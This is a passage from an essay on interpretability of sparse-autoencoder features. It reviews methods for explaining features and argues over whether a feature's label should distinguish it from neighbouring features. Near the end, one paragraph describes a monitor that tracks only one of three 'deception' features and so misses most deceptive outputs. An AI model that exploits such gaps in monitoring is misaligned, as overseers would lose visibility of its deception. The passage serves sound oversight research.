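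The new method succeeded on a real spider-web neuron. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but its quiet images contained insects and spiders without webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The method failed on an elephant neuron. The quiet images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of the embedding's animal content, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

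The same problem was worse for images of skin lesions, where the top and quiet images had an average similarity of 0.96. With a fixed list of diagnoses and the subtraction at full strength, the labels' correlation with the activations was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens. So the more similar the compared images are, the more useful information the subtraction removes. A written explanation can avoid this by naming both the general kind and the difference, as "the black dog" does.

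Quiet examples also can't separate properties that always occur together. Gu and colleagues give the example of a pattern's texture and colour. If every striped bird in a collection is also brown, no photograph in it shows whether a feature responds to the stripes or the colour. An explainer then needs new examples, which are easier to make for text than for images.

### Rewarding explanations that make the feature fire

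SAEExplainer, which He and colleagues published in June 2026, learns from texts that a language model writes for the purpose. The explainer is a copy of the model under study. It gets no example texts, only the feature's direction, which the researchers add to the copy's own activations after its second layer. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The explainer learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations of 10,000 to 40,000 features.
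2. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features, it writes six candidate explanations.
3. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred half of a pair. The rejected half is usually the best candidate that scores at least 15% lower, so it is often plausible.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, makes the preferred explanations more likely relative to the rejected ones.
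6. The improved explainer writes new candidates, and steps 2 to 5 run a second time.

The explanations often get narrower over successive rounds. For one feature, the explainer first wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of ten sentences written from this explanation activated the feature strongly. After one round, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and eight of ten sentences written from it activated the feature strongly. After the second round, it mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all ten did.

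Broad explanations do worse in this training because texts written from them can miss the feature. But only the best of four texts counts, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose an explanation fits two features equally well, and each text written from it activates one of them at random. The chance that at least one of the four texts activates the target is $1-(1/2)^4$, or 94%, so the explanation nearly always gets a high score. If it fits eleven features, the chance drops to 32%. Averaging the four activations instead would roughly halve the score of the explanation that fits two features.

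The training also doesn't penalize explanations that are too narrow. If the ship feature fires weakly on other navies, an explanation about the Royal Navy still receives the full score. He and colleagues found a related trade-off when they varied the number of candidates. With ten candidates instead of two, texts written from the explanations were more likely to make the feature fire, but the explanations were worse at identifying its effect on the model's output. They suspect that aiming for the highest activation narrows the meaning.

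### What the collision test measures

He and colleagues also tested whether different features get different explanations. They took 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which form about two million pairs, and computed two similarities for each pair, one between the features' directions and one between embeddings of their explanations. Let $D$ be the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions. The Feature Semantic Similarity Rate is the share of pairs in $D$ whose explanations are among the most similar 10% of all pairs:

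$$\mathrm{FSSR}=\frac{|\{(i,j)\in D : s_{ij}\ge q_{90}\}|}{|D|}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two explanations, and $q_{90}$ is the cutoff for the top 10%. A lower rate is better.

| Explainer | FSSR | Average similarity of explanations in D |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

Assigning explanations to features at random would score about 10%, so the default labels did worse than chance. One reason may be that the least similar directions include opposite ones, which can belong to related features. Broad phrases also make the labels overlap. The default labels for a feature about HTML styling and one about database code both began with "Technical terms related to", while SAEExplainer named the specific elements and functions.

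The comparison favours SAEExplainer because the test gives higher scores to explanations that differ when the directions do. SAEExplainer gets those directions as input, whereas the other explainers worked from texts.

The test also doesn't measure whether explanations distinguish close neighbours, since $D$ contains only the most distant pairs. If an explainer gave every feature the same explanation as its nearest neighbour, the rate might hardly change. He and colleagues show one close pair, in which SAEExplainer described one feature as "Instances of the verb 'has' in various contexts" and the other as "Instances of the verb 'have' in various forms". "Has" is a form of "have", so the second phrase fits both features, though the explanation goes on to stress "have" and "had". He and colleagues count it as a strength of SAEExplainer that related features get similar explanations. That is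 reasonable for a map of topics, but it doesn't help someone tell the two features apart.

### Testing hypotheses and reading directions

Han and colleagues' explainer, SAGE, revises its explanations after testing them on new sentences. GPT-5 starts with four hypotheses about a feature, including at least one about what should not activate it. After each test, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another sentence. The final explanation combines the accepted hypotheses.

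Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with one-pass explanations, also by GPT-5, for ten features in each of twelve layers. On average, 59% of the sentences written from SAGE's explanations strongly activated the feature, compared with 30% for the one-pass explanations. But when a judge used the explanations to predict activations on existing texts, the average correlation with the actual activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71 with SAGE. The smaller gain makes sense if existing texts rarely contain the near misses that show an explanation is too broad.

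In one test, SAGE gave a feature for locks in program code (which stop two processes from using the same data at once) the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, and the final explanation excludes ordinary uses of "lock". This would rule out a neighbouring feature for door locks, if there is one. SAGE doesn't check whether there is, so it may exclude things that no neighbour responds to and miss exclusions that would rule out real neighbours.

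It could check with little extra computation. An SAE's encoder computes the activations of all its features together, so when a sentence doesn't activate the target feature, the same pass shows which other features it does activate. But the testing itself uses about 26,500 tokens a turn, so a single turn for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 430 million tokens.

*SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, describes an explainer that also works from the feature's direction alone. It learns from Neuronpedia explanations that passed a filter for specificity and accuracy, and gets no feedback from activations. Some of its labels are narrower than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that always fires most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the explainer's is "forever".

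The main score can't show how typical this is, because the judge comparing each new label with Neuronpedia's accepts it even if one is broader than the other. It would accept "plural nouns" for a feature labelled "plural animate nouns". The judge accepted the best version's labels for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set.

The researchers also list pairs of features with nearly the same label, such as "lessons learned" and "lessons", or "recent events and time" and "recent events". The directions in these pairs are almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.09 and 0.18. The researchers chose the pairs to illustrate something else, so the pairs don't show how common such overlaps are. But they suggest that giving an explainer a feature's direction isn't enough to produce a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The direction uniquely identifies the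 feature, but an explainer that gets one direction at a time has no information about which other features are in the dictionary.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders come closer to rewarding a text for singling something out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

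$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor plays the part of the listener in the Rational Speech Act model, and a text is good if the reconstructor can recover the right vector from it. But the referent is the model's state at one token of one text, not a unit, and many features may contribute to that state.

The objective also penalises a shared text much less when the activations are similar. If two equally likely activations get the same text, the reconstructor's best output is their midpoint, and each has a squared error of a quarter of the squared distance between them. For vectors of length 1, which the researchers use, that error is 0.5 if they are at right angles but only 0.05 if their cosine similarity is 0.9. Training therefore does little to separate the near-duplicates that are hardest to tell apart.

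The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but their texts contain false details. For example, a text about a passage on a historical dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. A text can therefore help the listener and still fail condition C1.

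One could adapt the idea to units by training a model to reconstruct a feature's direction from its explanation. The explanation would pass if the dictionary direction nearest to the reconstruction was that feature's own.

### Checking a draft against its neighbours

None of these explainers compares a draft with particular neighbours. The procedure below would, but nobody seems to have tested it. It is a version of the Greedy Heuristic in which the explainer has to propose the properties itself.

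1. List the target's neighbours before writing anything, using both McCann's overlap measure and the similarity of directions.
2. Draft an explanation from the target's firing texts.
3. For each neighbour, show a judge the draft and two sets of eight texts, one that fires the target and one that fires the neighbour, and ask which set the draft describes. Do this ten times with new texts. If the judge is right fewer than nine times, the draft also fits the neighbour.
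4. Show the explainer the texts of the neighbours that the draft still fits, next to the target's, and ask for properties that might separate them. Discard any that are false of the target.
5. Add the property that removes the most neighbours, and go back to step 4.
6. Stop when no neighbours are left or no proposed property removes any.

A judge who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so few neighbours would drop out by luck.

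Take the Qwen feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", and suppose it has the five neighbours below. The neighbours are invented. The draft is Neuronpedia's description, negative contractions with "n't", which fits all of them. The explainer proposes three properties:

| Neighbour fires on | Does "present tense" remove it? | Does "only 'can't'" remove it? | Does "in every kind of text" remove it? |
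|---|---|---|---|
| "don't" | no | yes | no |
| "isn't" | no | yes | no |
| "won't" | yes | yes | no |
| "can't", but only in song lyrics | no | no | yes |
| the same tokens as the target | no | no | no |

The procedure adds "only 'can't'" first because it rules out three neighbours, and this makes "negative contractions" unnecessary. "In every kind of text" then rules out the lyrics feature. It also leads the judge to expect varied texts, though it doesn't narrow down where the target fires. "Present tense" doesn't rule out the last neighbour, so the procedure stops with "the word 'can't', in every kind of text (one of two features)".

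With ten comparisons for each property and remaining neighbour, the example takes 250 calls to the judge, compared with 20 for an ordinary detection score. That is probably too many for a whole dictionary, but manageable for the features in one circuit. The comparisons also need up to 80 different texts for each unit, and features that rarely fire may not have that many.

The note "one of two features" means only that no proposed property distinguished them. A better explainer might still detect a difference in when they fire, and an intervention might reveal a difference in their effects.

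## Whether an explanation ought to single out its unit

Spending up to 250 judge calls on one explanation makes sense only if an explanation ought to single out its unit. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. People use explanations to say which unit did something.
2. A description that fits several units doesn't settle which of them did it.
3. A score should reward explanations for doing what people use them for.

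If all three are true, scores should reward explanations that single out their units. McCann argues along these lines. Researchers working on circuits, steering and auditing treat a feature's label as if it referred to that feature. According to McCann, "the model uses a plural-noun feature to do X" means only that the model uses one of the many features with that label. McCann even says that explanations are good "only insofar as they distinguish features from each other".

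That remark goes too far. "Feature 12085 in layer 6" distinguishes its feature from every other feature in the dictionary, but it explains nothing, because nobody could use it to predict even one text on which the feature fires. A sensible version of the standard must require an explanation to single out the unit by what the unit does. The discrimination score meets this condition, since a judge who reads only "feature 12085 in layer 6" has to guess.

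### Units already have addresses

The same example suggests an objection to the first premise. Every feature has an address, consisting of its model, its SAE and its number in the dictionary. Researchers can use this address, which no two features share, to specify which feature did something. The explanation then only has to give true and useful information about that feature, and "plural nouns" can do this no matter how many other features share the label.

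Two classic papers on descriptions help to show how far this objection reaches. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, analysed sentences of the form "the F is G" and held that "the", strictly used, implies that there is exactly one F. Cohen (2008) writes the analysis in modern notation:

$$\exists x\,\big(Fx \wedge Gx \wedge \forall y\,(Fy \to y=x)\big)$$

"The F is G" means that something is F, it is G, and nothing else is F. Suppose a model has 20 plural-noun features. "The plural-noun feature promotes 'are'" is then false, even if all 20 promote "are". "A plural-noun feature promotes 'are'" is true if at least one does. Changing "the" to "a" corrects the claim without requiring a better label. Russell makes the same correction to "the son of So-and-so" when the man has several sons, and McCann's rewording of circuit claims amounts to this too.

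Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that Russell had overlooked one use of descriptions. Suppose someone finds Smith brutally murdered and exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane." The speaker means whoever murdered Smith. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in court, and someone watching says the same sentence, meaning Jones. In this referential use, the description is only a way of drawing attention to Jones, and "another description or a name, would do as well". The speaker has referred to Jones even if Jones turns out to be innocent. Donnellan also accepts that a speaker can refer to something with a description that fits more than one thing.

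People use labels in both ways. A researcher looking at the page for a feature that responds to the letters "coff" might tell a colleague that "the coffee feature" also fires on "coffin". The colleague knows which feature this is, although the label is wrong and many other features have labels about coffee. The feature's address would work just as well. But someone who asks for "the feature that detects Portuguese" in order to switch it off has no particular feature in mind and no address to give. If two features fit the description, the request doesn't settle which one to switch off, just as "bring me the book on the table" doesn't settle which book to bring when there are two on the table.

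The address objection therefore succeeds only against the referential use, not the attributive one. This is a problem for the comparison with referring expressions, because Dale and Reiter's algorithms start from a known referent and so model the referential use, where units need descriptions least. People use descriptions like "the black dog" because dogs, unlike units, don't have index numbers. Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan’s Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, proposed that a computational model of referring should account for both uses.

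One reply to the objection is that readers often see a label without its address. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Each box in its diagram stands for a group of similar features and has a label such as "say DAG". Readers can see the features by hovering over the box, but a printed copy or a one-sentence summary leaves them out. Donnellan points out that a speaker can refer to someone even if the audience picks out the wrong person. Similarly, researchers may know exactly which features they mean while their readers don't.

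Printing the addresses would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to reason from the labels. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model reads descriptions of the features in a circuit and groups the features. On questions that take two steps to reach a capital city, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Index numbers wouldn't have helped it do this, because they don't describe what a feature does.

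Human readers have the same difficulty. Suppose a diagram labels two features "plural nouns (12085)" and "plural nouns (3310)", and only the first fires in algebra texts. Readers can see that the features are different, but they can't tell which one to expect in a new algebra problem. All that remains of the first premise is that readers sometimes need to know how units differ in behaviour, and they can't learn this from an address.

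### Units that do the same job

The second premise assumes that there is always a fact about which unit did something. Suppose two units fire on the same tokens with the same strength and push the model towards the same words, and the model writes "are" as long as at least one of them is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model write "is". The question of which one produced "are" then has no answer. The most anyone can say about what each unit does is that it is "one of two features for plural nouns, either of which is enough". Marking this explanation down for not singling out one unit would penalise the explainer for a fact about the model.

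Real cases are rarely this clean. Features with the same label may be duplicates like the twins, arbitrary parts of a single concept, or different features under a vague label. McCann suggests separating "benign" from "pernicious" collisions and leaves the method to later work. Three kinds of evidence would help:

| | Duplicates | Arbitrary parts of one concept | Different features, vague label |
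|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on which they fire | the same | different, or partly overlapping | usually different |
| Effect of removing each one | the same | similar in kind, on different texts | often different |
| After retraining the SAE | no clear prediction | the boundaries move, but the parts together cover the same ground | similar features return |
| What an accurate explanation can add | "one of two" | which part this feature covers, in this SAE | how the features differ |

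The effect of removing a feature is the best evidence for duplicates, and Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows how to measure it. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image model, each from a different random seed, and paired features whose directions were most alike. Li then removed one feature of a pair, separately removed the other, and compared the changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner, the error is

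$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. An error of 0 means the two removals have exactly the same effect, and a partner whose removal does nothing gets an error of 1. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the error was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners.

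Similar directions alone are poor evidence of duplication. When Li kept every feature's direction but shuffled the weights that determine when the features fire, the paired directions were identical and still no pair passed. A cheaper check compares what the two features add at their own layer:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across the test images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are the same, the error is $2-2\rho$, so a pair passes only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875. On the first set of test images, this check disagreed with the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

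Li compared features from different SAEs, but the same comparison should work within one dictionary. It fails, however, if either twin alone is enough to produce "are", because removing one then changes nothing and leaves no effects to compare. Researchers would have to remove both together. For features in different layers, they would also have to check whether removing the earlier one stops the later one from activating. If it does, the two may be successive steps in one process rather than duplicates.

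Arbitrary parts are harder to recognise. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a feature as split only if the parts hardly overlap, but parts that don't overlap can still be divided arbitrarily. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A label can state these differences, which someone studying base64 might want to know. The split between "state" and all other words beginning with "sta" looks much less meaningful.

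Some concepts may have no natural boundaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves and surfaces. An SAE can cover such a curve with features that each respond to one stretch of it, and the stretches can begin and end anywhere. One training run might produce a feature for 10 to 20 degrees and another a feature for 14 to 23. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such features make sense only together, and that someone who inspects one alone may see a meaning that isn't there.

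Retraining the SAE can reveal such cases, since arbitrary boundaries should move while the region that the features cover stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. When those features lay close together in a low-dimensional region, the SAEs found the region but not the individual features. In GPT-2, removing the features that did not recur after retraining did much less harm to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features.

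A feature may also fail to recur because the SAE was trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a close match in the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even the smallest run reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the largest, with mostly different features. A moved boundary is therefore better evidence of an arbitrary split when both SAEs were trained on plenty of data.

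The second premise is therefore most convincing when a vague label covers different features, such as the plural-noun features for algebra and for scientific writing, if those turn out to be stable. For arbitrary parts, the question "which feature did it?" has an answer, but the answer is more a fact about one SAE than about the model.

### What else explanations are for

The third premise says that a score should reward an explanation for doing what people use it for. But people also use explanations to group units, and a shared label helps with that. Ameisen and colleagues report that a circuit graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after they remove the less important ones. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced researcher can need about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt.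 Much of that work is finding features that belong together and giving them a common name. If 40 such features each had a distinct label, the researcher would have to work out again what they have in common.

Gottlob Frege's theory of descriptions suits circuit diagrams better than Russell's does. On Frege's theory, as Russell reports it, "the only son" of a man with ten sons stands for the class of all his sons. Russell thought this plainly artificial, but a box labelled "plural nouns" often stands for the whole class of plural-noun features, and readers seem to have no trouble with it.

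Specific labels can also be harder to use. Suppose feature 12085 fires on about 400 different plural nouns, but only in algebra texts, and other features cover plural nouns in other kinds of text. An explainer could list twenty of its tokens, such as "polynomials", "roots" and "matrices", chosen so that no other feature fires on all twenty. The list is true only of feature 12085, but it covers just 5% of the words on which the feature fires, and a reader could easily miss that the feature fires only in algebra texts.

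A list can be a good explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features often respond to a small set of tokens, such as punctuation marks or fragments of words. If a feature fires on twenty tokens and nothing else, listing them explains its firing completely. The explanation should then include a note that the list is complete, because readers will otherwise look for a pattern and expect the feature to fire on similar words.

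*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science to interpretability, and singling out one unit isn't among them. The criteria include accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observed data), fruitfulness (how well it predicts new data), precision (how specific its claims are), simplicity, and unification (how well it connects separate observations).

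Precision comes closest, because an explanation that makes narrower claims usually fits fewer units. But the two can come apart. An exact description of the twins' behaviour is precise and fits both, while an address fits one unit and predicts nothing. This table compares four explanations of feature 12085:

| Explanation | Singles out the feature? | Predicts new firings? | Short? | Shows what it shares with other features? |
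|---|---|---|---|---|
| "feature 12085 in layer 6" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "plural nouns" | no | too many | yes | yes |
| the list of twenty tokens | yes | very few | no | no |
| "plural nouns in algebra texts" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which means that no small edit should improve

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex the explanation $E$ is. The list of tokens does badly on this. If the feature turns out to fire on "vectors" as well, the explainer can add the word, and if it often does, the better fit will outweigh the extra length. "Plural nouns in algebra texts" already predicts "vectors", and would be in trouble if the feature stayed silent.

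Unification is the criterion that seems to conflict with singling out units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure a closely related property, co-explanation, by how much more probable an explanation makes the observations together than separately:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E) - \sum_i \log P(x_i\mid E)$$

Suppose half of all nouns are plural, and two features both fire on exactly the plural ones. Given the explanation "both fire on plural nouns", each feature has a 1/2 chance of firing on the next noun, and so does the pair, because they always fire together. If the features were independent, the chance that both fire would be 1/4. When both fire, the shared explanation therefore gains $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit over assuming independence. A reader given two explanations with no terms in common could miss this regularity.

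However, the conflict arises mostly when labels are identical. "Plural nouns in algebra texts" and "plural nouns in scientific texts" share a term but also show the difference. The extra words take some effort, and whether they are worth it depends on the question, as it does with captions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a more basic worry, asking whether cataloguing features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. Giving each species a unique name wouldn't resolve this worry. But a biologist who gave two species the same name could easily get their interactions wrong, so a theory may need good distinctions before it can explain how things interact. Either way, singling out units is at most one thing a score should reward. McCann accepts this, and wants discrimination scores to complement the existing ones.

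### What each use needs

The argument for singling out a unit is strongest for search, because people who search for a feature have only a description and can't use its address until they have found it. Someone who searches for "Portuguese" needs labels that distinguish the features in the results. It doesn't matter if the chosen feature shares its label with one in another model. If two results are duplicates, the most useful label marks them as duplicates, so the searcher can take either or both.

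To steer a model towards some behaviour, a researcher needs the feature's address and a correct account of its effect, but may not need to know when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features that are useless for monitoring but can steer the model. Removing them had no effect, while pushing the activations along their directions had strong and specific effects. For such features, the contrast set should consist of features with similar effects, and an explanation based on the texts on which they fire would leave out what the researcher needs to know.

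A single feature may also be the wrong thing to steer. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. They argue that turning up one feature instead pushes the activations off the curve, which would explain why steering with single features is often unreliable. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announces a tool that can steer groups of features as well as single ones. For a group, a label for what the members do together matters more than the members' own labels.

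In claims about circuits, the requirements for a label depend on whether the claim is about one feature or a group. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine selected features together cut a model's accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. This supports a claim about the nine selected features as a group, for which a shared label and a list of their addresses are enough.

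To claim that one of the nine does something the others don't, researchers would have to test it separately and say how it differs. The label also has to describe the feature's effects correctly, and Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that researchers often haven't checked labels by intervening on the features. Ghosh and colleagues say that researchers making claims about individual features also need to check that those features recur.

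Suppose an auditor reads that "the deception feature" stayed inactive during a test, but the model has three deception features, each of which fires on a different third of deceptive texts. A monitor that tracks only one of them misses two thirds of the cases. On Russell's analysis, the sentence the auditor read is false because it implies that there is only one such feature, but the auditor may well find it reassuring.

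A more specific label would help by showing that the feature covers only one kind of deception. But the auditor mainly needs a list of every feature that fits the description "deception", including duplicates. Anyone using a monitor that relies on these features also needs to know how often they fire when they should. Auditors should therefore want to know about collisions. If an explainer gave the three features labels with no common term, an auditor who found one would have a harder time finding the other two.

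A researcher building a general theory of how models represent grammatical number is interested in plural-noun features as a kind. It hardly matters which of them is number 12085, and a description that fits only that feature in one training run is of little use to the theory. Terms that cover many features are more useful, provided that those features work alike. To check that, the researcher still has to look for differences between features with the same label, for example by removing each one and comparing the effects.
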